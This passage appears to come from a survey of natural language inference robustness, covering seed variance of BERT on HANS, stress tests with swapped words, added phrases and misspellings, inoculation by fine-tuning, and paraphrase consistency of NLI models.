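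The hundred runs may understate the variation, because they all began with the same pre-trained BERT. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pre-training would make the copies differ more. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this for a different behaviour, gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The average bias varied about twice as much between pre-training runs as it would have if pre-training made no difference.

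### Two groups of copies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a cause of the variation in the weights of the same hundred copies. They took two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B and computed mixtures of them:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

They then measured each mixture's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, on MNLI items. Two copies lie in the same "basin" of the loss surface if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other, and are separated by a barrier if it rises in between.

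The copies fell into two groups, with 12 in the smaller one. On the non-entailed lexical overlap items, the smaller group averaged 9.6% and the larger 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues think the smaller group treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words, while the larger group has learned more about grammar, including the constituent shortcut.

The groups also differed slightly in MNLI accuracy, at 83.9% and 84.4%, so accuracy was somewhat informative about lexical overlap. However, copies with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do worse on the items where the constituent shortcut fails. Choosing the copy with the highest MNLI score would therefore slightly favour robustness to lexical overlap at the expense of robustness to the constituent shortcut.

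Longer training may not move a copy out of the worse group. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during training on a paraphrase task and found that some near the boundary between two groups crossed it, but those well inside a group moved deeper into it. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did better on lexical overlap and formed no clear groups, so the split does not occur in all models trained on MNLI.

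The difference seems to arise late in the network. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst copies on lexical overlap and joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. Joining two good copies or two bad ones barely lowered MNLI accuracy. Joining a good copy to a bad one lowered it a lot, but only when more than three quarters of the layers came from the copy supplying the lower layers. MNLI items can therefore help to separate good copies from bad ones, even though the copies' own MNLI accuracy is a poor guide.

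### Whether the spread is only noise

The large swings in HANS scores may also reflect the test more than the models. HANS items are so similar that a thousand of them may contain far less information than a thousand ordinary items.

Zhou and colleagues worked out where the swings come from. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N items is

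Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term measures how much each item varies by itself, and the second measures how much items vary together. For BERT-base on HANS, the total standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first term alone would have given 0.10. On MNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18. So nearly all the instability on HANS comes from items that become right or wrong together, and these items often share a template.

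The overall HANS score hides much of this variation. Across the hundred BERT models, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items had a standard deviation of 12 points, but these items make up only a sixth of the test, so a 12-point difference on them changes the overall score by only two points.

If the swap items were independent, a copy that got 19% of the 1,000 right would have a standard error of 1.2 points, but the observed spread was 17 points. Sampling error could explain the whole spread only if the 1,000 items gave about as much information as five independent ones. In a sense they might, because a model that has learned to tell subjects from objects should get most of them right. That would still be a real difference between models, and it should show up again on new sentences from the same template.

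Training runs can also differ in accuracy through noise alone. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers and found that, after full training, the runs that scored best on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half. The runs made nearly independent errors, unlike the BERT copies on HANS. Jordan also found that this pattern does not hold when the test data differ systematically from the training data, as HANS does from MNLI.

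Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%, and a general tendency to predict "entailment" less often can explain only a small part of that spread. Copies with this tendency should also have lost accuracy on the items where "entailment" is correct, but accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap items stayed between 93% and 98%.

So the differences between copies are real. But the objection is right that a score on simple sentences about senators and doctors is a narrow measure of grammar, however many items it includes, and that a single run is a noisy estimate of what an architecture usually does. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping such tests and reporting several runs with both variance terms. They found similar instability in larger BERT and RoBERTa models. Using some HANS items to choose when to stop training raised BERT's average on the remaining items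 from 61.6% to 64.3%, but barely reduced the standard deviation, from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### Repeats and newer models

Two recent studies also fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) fine-tuned it ten times, following the set-up of the hundred-copy experiment, which Min had also worked on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) fine-tuned it three times.

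| Study | Runs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 | 84% | 57% |
| Zhou and colleagues (a fifth of HANS) | 10 | 85.1% | 61.6% |
| Min and colleagues | 10 | 84% | 52% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 3 | 84.6% | 52.4% |

The average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points has a standard error of about half a point, so random seeds are unlikely to explain differences of five or ten points between laboratories. Something else must differ, perhaps the software or the training settings, and it has almost no effect on MNLI accuracy. An average over seeds from one laboratory therefore doesn't fully describe an architecture. The spread between runs has also persisted. On non-entailed lexical overlap items, Ravuru and Srivastava got an average of 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. RoBERTa-base, which is about the same size as BERT-base, reached 74.5% on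 HANS as a whole.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned larger language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on only 128 items from MNLI or SNLI. The models' average HANS scores ranged from 51% to 67%. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 89.0% on two-class MNLI and 59.3% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three runs. Because the training set was so small, these scores are a poor guide to what the models could learn from all of MNLI.

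Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one challenge set does so on others. They predicted each challenge-set score during training from accuracy on the training benchmark, then correlated the prediction errors across challenge sets. The correlations were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign could change from one model to the next. A good HANS score is therefore not a reliable sign of general robustness.

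Models that receive the task as a written instruction do much better than BERT. Min and colleagues got 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS from OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning. When they added a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, HANS accuracy rose to 87% but MNLI accuracy fell to 75%. The summaries exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to answer "non-entailment", so the higher HANS score did not reflect better understanding. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The leading models of 2026 would probably score higher, but they may have seen HANS items in training because the dataset has been public since 2019.

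## Stress tests with swapped words, added phrases and misspellings

HANS tests whether a model follows sentence structure. Other challenge sets keep the structure simple and test whether a model can identify how two words are related, or whether it can ignore an irrelevant phrase or a typing error.

### One replaced word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) creates hypotheses by replacing one word in premises from SNLI's training set. The context stays the same, so the label depends on the word pair. "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" contradict each other because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment, and replacing "wine" with "champagne" gives a neutral pair.

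As in MoNLI, all the replacement words occur in SNLI's training set. Glockner and colleagues discarded any item that even one of its three annotators found incorrect or ungrammatical. They estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, so the new items are easier for people.

| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI | One-word replacements | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
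| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |

These four models rank in the same order on SNLI as on the replacements, but their SNLI accuracy is a poor guide to how far apart they are on the replacements. KIM, a version of ESIM that can also look up word relations in WordNet, leads ESIM by less than a point on SNLI and by almost 18 points on the replacements. Adding MNLI to the training data helped the other three models, but they still lost between 11 and 19 points.

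ESIM seems to have learned word pairs largely one at a time. It got 40.2% of test items right when their word pair had never appeared in a training item labelled "contradiction", 70.6% when the pair had appeared one to four times, and 98.5% when it had appeared a hundred times or more. It got 96.1% right on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3.3% on planets.

BERT largely solved the test. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, fine-tuned both sizes of BERT on MNLI and got 92.2% and 94.2%. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model in the table, because 7,164 of the 8,193 items are contradictions. But BERT isn't just answering "contradiction". Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned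 it on SNLI, and it got 98% of the entailments and 93% of the contradictions right.

Li and colleagues also noticed that only 32 of the 982 entailments run in one direction, from a specific term to a more general one, while the rest are paraphrases. When they swapped premise and hypothesis in those 32 items, BERT's accuracy fell by 97 points because it classified the pairs as entailments only in the original direction, if at all. ESIM's accuracy fell by 25 points, which suggests that its predictions mostly didn't depend on direction. Captions rarely contain negation, so these results fit the other evidence that BERT-type models can identify the more general of two terms but fail to adjust for a downward context.

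### Six tests built from one model's mistakes

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 errors made by the best sentence-encoding model on MNLI at the time, a stack of recurrent networks, and sorted them by apparent cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation words for 13%, while 26% had no visible cause. They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of test items for six of the weaknesses.

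| Test | What the program does | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replaces a word with its opposite | "justified itself by failure" becomes "justified itself by success" | Contradiction |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | Tim has 350 pounds of cement / Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement | Set by rule, here entailment |
| Word overlap | Adds a phrase to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | Unchanged |
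| Negation | Adds a phrase with "not" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | | Unchanged |
| Spelling errors | Misspells one word of the hypothesis | "the" becomes "teh" | Unchanged |

The added phrases are always true, so joining one to a statement with "and" does not change the cases in which the statement is true, and the label stays the same. The name "word overlap" is a little confusing, since the phrase adds words that the premise lacks and so lowers the overlap. A model that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment should therefore predict "neutral" more often.

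The last four tests make irrelevant changes, although Naik and colleagues report accuracy and not needless flips. The drop in accuracy is a lower limit on the rate of needless flips, because each answer that goes from correct to wrong is a needless flip. A model whose accuracy falls by 20 points must have flipped on at least 20% of the items.

Naik and colleagues tested six older models. The stacked network had the highest matched MNLI accuracy, 74.2%, but came last on word overlap, negation, spelling and numerical reasoning. A plain recurrent network with 70.2% on MNLI beat it on five of the six tests. However, Naik and colleagues modelled the tests on the stacked network's errors, which weakens the evidence that MNLI accuracy fails to predict robustness. ANLI similarly disadvantages RoBERTa, whose errors were used to build it.

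### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned on MNLI. XLNet is similar in design to the other two and learns in pre-training to predict words in varying orders. The scores are for the matched sets, except for numerical reasoning, which has only one set.

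| Test | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT | Same order as on MNLI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unaltered | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.0% | |
| Length mismatch | 87.5% | 87.2% | 83.7% | Yes |
| Spelling errors | 85.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Numerical reasoning | 64.9% | 63.9% | 56.8% | Yes |
| Word overlap | 64.3% | 71.0% | 61.2% | No, XLNet leads |
| Negation | 59.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% | No, XLNet leads |
| Antonymy | 63.9% | 74.7% | 64.6% | No, XLNet leads and RoBERTa is last |

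All three models handle misspellings and a long premise well. Adding a short phrase to the end of the hypothesis lowers their accuracy far more. RoBERTa falls from 90.0% to 64.3% on word overlap, so it changed its answer on at least a quarter of the items even though the correct answer stayed the same.

The models' order on MNLI holds for three tests and fails for the other three, but some of these comparisons are very weak evidence. Aspillaga and colleagues give only one score per model, and Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the numerical test differed by as much as ten points between training runs of the same model. The one-point gaps between RoBERTa and XLNet, in RoBERTa's favor on the numerical test and in XLNet's on negation, are therefore no evidence about whether the order holds. After adjusting for test size, the spread between runs of large models was at most about 2.6 times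 the spread on MNLI for length and spelling, but 9 to 16 times for word overlap and negation. So the order holds most clearly on the tests where scores are stable and the models lose little accuracy.

XLNet's leads on antonymy and word overlap are too large to dismiss so easily. But in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) took the median of three runs and found RoBERTa ahead of XLNet, by 73.4% to 72.4%, on the average of the four tests that keep the label. In the table, XLNet leads by about a point on the same average. It would be unwise to choose between the two models on this evidence, but BERT is behind both in each study.

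Aspillaga and colleagues also report that, on negation, BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailments for neutral items, while RoBERTa apparently did the reverse. On numerical reasoning, XLNet did best on entailments and RoBERTa on neutral items. Both differences would be explained if someone had swapped "entailment" and "neutral" when reading RoBERTa's outputs. This is only a guess, but released models do order their labels differently, and such a mistake would not affect the accuracy figures if it occurred only in the error analysis.

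Adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but adding it five times left accuracy almost unchanged. If lower word overlap caused the errors, more repetitions should have caused more of them. Perhaps XLNet handles one added phrase as an extra detail, which in MNLI often makes a hypothesis neutral, but handles five in a row as noise.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

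A low score on a stress test could mean that the model can't learn the skill or that its training data never required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these two explanations apart. They take a model trained on the original benchmark, train it further on a small number of stress-test items (at most 1,000), then measure its accuracy on the benchmark and the rest of the stress test.

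| Stress-test accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Suggested reading | Tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to close the gap | Holds | The original training data lacked such items | Word overlap, negation |
| Stays low | Holds | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't repair | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Usually rises | Falls | The stress test and the benchmark reward different answers, perhaps because one has shortcuts of its own | Numerical reasoning |

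Liu and colleagues tried this on ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MNLI. On word overlap and negation, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap with just 100 items, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set. The model could evidently learn to ignore the added phrase but had not learned to do so from MNLI.

On misspellings, by contrast, neither model improved much, and a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better. Liu and colleagues call this outcome a fundamental weakness of the model. That holds for the models they tested but not for neural networks in general, since RoBERTa loses less than five points on misspelled items without any inoculation. The finding on length is weaker still, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that test to begin with.

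On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 items, while its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from 100 sentences. Liu and colleagues looked for an easier route and found three rules that classify 82% of the test:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
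3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for about two thirds of the remaining 3,697.

The rules don't quite match the recipe from Naik and colleagues, whose program adds "more than" or "less than" to the hypothesis to make an entailment, then swaps the two sentences to make a neutral item. Rules 2 and 3 should therefore be the other way round. Liu and colleagues may have mixed up the two sentences only in their description. But if the sentences are also swapped in the released file, many of its labels are wrong, so the file is worth checking. Either way, the rules score 17 points higher than RoBERTa without ever comparing two numbers.

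The same reasoning applies to the training experiments on negation. BERT gained from training on negated MoNLI items without losing accuracy on SNLI, which suggests gaps in SNLI. Training on HELP, however, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa-large on inferences from tables, after inoculation with only 100 to 300 altered items.

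A model can close a gap without learning the skill, though. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a BERT model on MNLI and then on their own items about numbers. With about 10,000 of these items it did well on new sentences, which by the logic of inoculation meant that MNLI was at fault. They then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy levelled off below 70%, even with 20,000 training items. BERT had probably memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare.

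Inoculation worked better for the grammatical pattern by which "I baked him a cake" implies "I baked a cake for him". After extra training on up to 4,000 examples, BERT applied the pattern to verbs that had not appeared in that training, but training on simple sentences prepared it poorly for complicated ones. Good results after inoculation therefore show only that the model can handle the kinds of examples it was then tested on.

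Naik and colleagues had already found the same limit with added phrases. They copied every MNLI training item, inserted "and false is not true" in each copy, and retrained the plain recurrent network on the originals and the copies. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. It scored 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead, so it had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on.

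### Whether a failure shows a lack of understanding

People don't end sentences with "and true is true". A reader would look for a reason for the phrase, since people normally assume that what a writer adds is relevant. On this view, a model that changes its answer when the phrase is added is reacting to strange text, so the change reveals little about how it understands normal text.

Naik and colleagues anticipated this and had three annotators label samples. The annotators' labels matched the intended ones for 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length items, about as often as for ordinary MNLI items. The added phrases don't confuse people, so the models' errors on these items seem to be real mistakes. Chien and Kalita call the items artificial and perhaps less meaningful than those in HANS, but still think that a robust system should pass. However, RoBERTa's 25-point drop on such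 unnatural text doesn't show how often it will fail on text that people actually write. Aspillaga and colleagues warn that some of their tests are much harsher than real use.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes more natural benchmarks for negation, in which Hossain and colleagues negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This can change the label, so a model has to interpret the negation to do well. By contrast, a model that ignored every "not" would do well on the stress test that adds a phrase.

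Shortcuts in the tests mostly cast doubt on high scores. A model that scores 80% on numerical reasoning may have found the three rules. The antonymy test is worse because every item is a contradiction, so a system that always gives that answer scores 100%. XLNet's ten-point lead there could come from a stronger tendency to answer "contradiction" when two sentences differ in one word. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues consider inoculation uninformative on this test. Glockner and colleagues advise against using their own unbalanced set for training or as a main benchmark. When a test has more than one label, reporting accuracy for each label, as Li and colleagues did, removes much of the problem.

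Wrong labels cast doubt on low scores. Replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always produce a contradiction. Naik and colleagues give the example "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", where changing "yes" to "no" leaves the meaning unclear. At least two of three annotators accepted the label for only 86% of the antonym items they checked. This may partly explain why the BERT model that got 93% of Glockner's contradictions right got only 56.1% on the matched antonymy test. Annotators had checked all of Glockner's items but only a sample of Naik's.

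Checking by hand doesn't remove every inconsistency. Li and colleagues found two items in Glockner's set about a woman at a market with onions, eggs, tomatoes and beans. Replacing the tomatoes with carrots is labelled neutral, but replacing them with pumpkins is labelled a contradiction. Her stall could hold all of these, so neutral seems the more sensible label for both. Such label noise can't explain ESIM's 3.3% accuracy on planets, or a 25-point drop when the only change is an added phrase that annotators easily ignored.

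Schlegel and colleagues distinguish between an architecture and a trained model, which settles part of the dispute. In their account, a stress test can support a conclusion about the architecture only if it has its own training items. Aspillaga and colleagues gave RoBERTa no such items, so we can conclude that fine-tuning on MNLI did not teach it to disregard an empty phrase, but not that it couldn't learn to.

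*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer language models on a different task, drawing conclusions from rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Neither negation nor longer arguments lowered accuracy consistently across models. Most models that scored above 90% overall also handled negation well, but versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the patterns with negation when given no worked examples. The problems contain no irrelevant phrases or misspellings, so they don't show whether adding "and true is true" would still cause errors in a current model.

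## Rewording the hypothesis without changing its meaning

Rewording a hypothesis is a more natural change than adding "and true is true", because people do express the same thought in different words. If the rewording keeps the meaning, the correct label stays the same, so any change in the model's prediction is a needless flip. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six NLI models this way and used each model's own predictions to decide which rewordings had kept the meaning.

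### The procedure

The six models are RoBERTa-large, BART-large, DistilBART and three sizes of DeBERTa, all fine-tuned on MNLI. DistilBART is a smaller network trained to imitate BART, and DeBERTa is a later BERT-type model that represents a word's identity and its position separately. The items come from MNLI, and from SNLI and ANLI, which these models had not trained on. Arakelyan and colleagues did the following for each model:

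1. They ran the model on the original items and kept those it labelled correctly.
2. They asked Flan-T5-XL, a language model trained to follow instructions, to rephrase the hypothesis while preserving its meaning.
3. They gave the NLI model the original hypothesis and the rewording as a pair, in both orders, and kept the rewording only if the model answered "entailment" both times. They continued until they had five rewordings.
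4. They paired the original premise with each rewording and checked whether the label changed.

In one of their examples, the premise is "There were beads of perspiration on his brow", the hypothesis is "Sweat built up upon his face" and the rewording is "The sweat had built up on his face". Suppose a model answers "entailment" for the premise and the original hypothesis, and "entailment" in both directions between the original hypothesis and the rewording, but "neutral" for the premise and the rewording. These answers can't all be right, because if the premise entails the original hypothesis and the original hypothesis entails the rewording, then the premise entails the rewording.

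The same reasoning covers the other labels. If the premise contradicts the original and the rewording entails the original, the premise must contradict the rewording. For neutral items, the original and the rewording must entail each other, so that neither is stronger than the other. *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels* (Wu and Last, 2025) tests models on rules of this kind without human labels, and notes that earlier studies covered variations of only two of the four rules.

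The rewordings were mild. On MNLI, the original hypotheses had 14.3 tokens on average and shared about 13 of them with their rewordings.

### What the 12.92% and 23.71% measure

Arakelyan and colleagues report average "performance degradations" of 12.92% on MNLI and 23.71% on the other datasets. These figures are the percentage of correctly answered items for which at least one of five rewordings changes the predicted label, not the fall in accuracy.

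A model with accuracy A and failure rate r gets the original and all five rewordings right on A(1 − r) of the items. For RoBERTa on MNLI, this is 90.56% × (1 − 0.1156), or 80.1%, which is 10.5 points below its accuracy on the originals. The failure rate is therefore a relative loss in accuracy, but only if the model must get all six versions of an item right to receive credit.

Ordinary accuracy on the rewordings would fall by less. An item fails if even one of its five rewordings changes the label, so a rate of 12.92% could mean that as few as 2.6% of the rewordings did so. Arakelyan and colleagues also left out the items that a model got wrong at first, and rewording can correct some of those.

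In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) reworded the premise, the hypothesis or both in 1,126 items from older inference tests. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI changed 8.0% of its predictions after the rewording (5.5% of its correct answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones), but its accuracy only fell from 83.8% to 82.6%.

The 23.71% is also an average of very different failure rates, which average 16.5% on SNLI and between 41% and 49% on the three rounds of ANLI. Arakelyan and colleagues weighted the datasets by size, and SNLI supplies 10,000 of the 13,200 items. But the failure rate covers only correctly answered items, and weighting by the number of those would give an average of about 20%.

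The rates for rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI are weak evidence about the effect of rewording. The models' three-label accuracy in those rounds was between 27% and 39%, and guessing gets 33%. Many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which can easily change when the wording does.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report a "strict" rate, meant to count only changes between entailment and contradiction. It averages 6.58% on MNLI. They conclude from this that about half of the changes go to the opposite label, but the rate also includes every change on neutral items, which have no opposite label.

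| Original label, MNLI | Any change | "Strict" change |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.41% | 2.78% |
| Neutral | 14.33% | 14.33% |
| Contradiction | 11.17% | 3.69% |

Among entailments and contradictions, only about a quarter of the failing items involved a switch to the opposite label, so complete reversals are much rarer than the strict rate suggests.

### More accurate models were more consistent

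The table gives each model's three-label accuracy and its failure rate.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI failures | SNLI accuracy | SNLI failures | ANLI round 1 accuracy | ANLI round 1 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 91.44% | 11.49% | 88.54% | 14.69% | 53.00% | 30.73% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.32% | 11.54% | 88.87% | 13.39% | 49.70% | 37.88% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.56% | 11.56% | 86.44% | 14.98% | 46.40% | 35.01% |
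| BART-large | 90.10% | 12.35% | 87.55% | 15.52% | 46.20% | 42.89% |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.77% | 13.81% | 84.39% | 17.01% | 35.10% | 48.99% |
| DistilBART | 87.17% | 16.80% | 84.37% | 23.68% | 41.40% | 52.30% |

On MNLI, ranking the models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by consistency, so the rank correlation between accuracy and failure rate is −1. It is −0.94 on SNLI and −0.89 on the first round of ANLI. The correlations for the later two rounds are +0.37 and −0.66, but accuracy there is too close to guessing for the order to mean much. Average ANLI accuracy also has a correlation of −0.71 with the failure rate on MNLI.

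The more accurate models really do seem steadier when the hypothesis is reworded, whereas with changes of context they made few needless flips mainly because they ignored the context. The evidence for this steadiness comes mostly from the two smallest models, though. The three lowest failure rates on MNLI are within 0.07 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Accuracy doesn't determine consistency either. DeBERTa-base and DistilBART have nearly the same accuracy on SNLI (84.39% and 84.37%), but DistilBART fails on 23.7% of the items it answered correctly, compared with 17.0% for DeBERTa-base. DistilBART is also less consistent than BART on every dataset. Training the smaller DistilBART to imitate BART apparently preserved more of BART's accuracy than of its consistency.

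The model families differ little at the large size. RoBERTa fails less often than BART on all five test sets, by between half a point and nine points, and neither RoBERTa nor DeBERTa-large is consistently better than the other. Moving from base to large models lowered the failure rate on every dataset, but moving from DeBERTa-large to DeBERTa-xlarge raised it on SNLI and on the second round of ANLI. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that size barely helps outside MNLI, which fits the second result but not the first.

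### How far accuracy forces consistency

Some link between accuracy and consistency is a matter of arithmetic. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define consistency as the probability that a model is either right on two phrasings of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, then

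consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)].

For a model with accuracy A over all phrasings, the lowest possible consistency is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which occurs when θ equals A for every problem. Consistency is therefore at least 68% at 80% accuracy and at least 90.5% at 95% accuracy. The minimum is high for a very accurate model because it makes few errors across the phrasings. High consistency doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent.

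Srikanth and colleagues had crowd workers write 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems from two tasks related to NLI. In the first, a model decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In the second, it chooses the better of two explanations. On the SNLI-based problems in the first task, RoBERTa-large had an estimated accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, where consistency is the chance that its answers to two paraphrases of the same problem are both right or both wrong. The minimum consistency at that accuracy is 74%, so most of its errors came from problems that were hard for it in any wording.

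Srikanth and colleagues varied the amount of data used to fine-tune RoBERTa. With 5% of the data or less, the model gave the same answer to every example, so it was highly consistent and about 50% accurate. With more data, its accuracy rose and its consistency fell. More pre-training raised both.

Srikanth and colleagues' comparison of RoBERTa and DeBERTa is harder to interpret. DeBERTa had higher test accuracy on all four datasets but lower consistency on three. However, they had chosen problems according to RoBERTa's confidence and reweighted the results to correct for this. Before the reweighting, DeBERTa was more consistent on all four.

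### Using the tested model as the judge

The design by Arakelyan and colleagues shows that a model's answers conflict without anyone having to decide what the sentences really mean. If the rewording changed the meaning, the model was wrong to call the two hypotheses equivalent. If it didn't, the model was wrong about one of them when paired with the premise.

Arakelyan and colleagues interpret a conflict in the answers as a failure to cope with rewording, but a weak model may instead have accepted a rewording that changes the meaning and then, correctly, changed its label. The BERT models tested on HANS, for example, would often accept "The artist mentioned the senators" as equivalent to "The senators mentioned the artist". The six models here are mostly stronger, and Flan-T5 probably rarely makes such a basic mistake. Still, each model had its own set of rewordings, and the weakest models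 may have accepted the worst ones, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and consistency.

Arakelyan and colleagues had two annotators check 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and reworded hypotheses. They report that the annotators marked 99% as equivalent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and is 1 if two annotators always agree.

These two figures are inconsistent if the annotators answered yes or no. With one disagreement in 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.94 requires each annotator to have rejected about nine pairs, not one. Perhaps 99% was the rate of agreement, or the annotators used a finer scale. Whether 1% or 9% of rewordings changed the meaning matters because each item has five rewordings. At 1%, they could affect up to 5% of the items, compared with the 12.92% that failed on MNLI. At 9%, there would be enough to account for every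 failure. Annotating only the rewordings that changed a label would show how many of the failures could be due to a change in meaning.

Other studies suggest that 1% is optimistic. Verma and colleagues had crowd workers approve each reworded sentence, then checked the complete items by hand. In 52 of 1,178 items (4%), the original label was no longer certain to be correct, even though the workers had judged the sentences similar in meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a reworded question only if both GPT-4.1-mini and a BART model fine-tuned on MNLI classified it as equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

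Entailment in NLI is also looser than in logic. Verma and colleagues describe it as what a premise would *likely* imply, and small uncertainties can add up over two steps of inference. An item near the border between entailment and neutral could therefore change label without an outright contradiction. Judging by their probabilities, the models were noticeably less confident on the rewordings that changed a label, which gives this explanation some support.

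The filter can also make the test too easy. Srikanth and colleagues tried using an NLI model to judge their paraphrases and found it too strict, because it rejected rewordings that leave the problem the same but are not exactly equivalent, such as "The man saved 10% with a coupon" for "The man got a discount". On three of their four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, which differed more from the originals. Bad rewordings may therefore raise the measured failure rates, while rewordings that stay too close to the original may lower them, and the available checks don't show which error is larger.

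Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, raise another problem. Rewording only the hypothesis changes how many words it shares with the premise, so a flip might come from a shortcut based on word overlap. They avoid this by replacing a word that appears in both sentences, such as "girl", with the same new word in each. This changes what the sentences are about but preserves the inference and the overlap.

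Their fine-tuned models, which included BERT, RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa, were about as accurate on these variants as on the original items. But when an item counted as solved only if a model got more than about half of its variants right, most models scored below their original accuracy. Changes in word overlap are therefore not the only cause of inconsistency.

### Language models that were not fine-tuned for NLI

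Verma and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on their items, using a written instruction without examples. It got 80.9% of the original items right, compared with 72.1% for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, but changed its answer slightly more often (10.1% of items versus 9.5%). They take this as a sign that better performance alone may not bring robustness. But the difference in changed answers is only seven items, so the two models are better described as equally consistent.

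Zgreabăn and colleagues tested two newer models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with six worked examples in the prompt. Both models were generally less accurate than the fine-tuned ones, and their scores fell especially steeply as the share of variants they had to get right rose. Both are small models from 2024, so we can't tell from this result how the leading models of 2026 would do.

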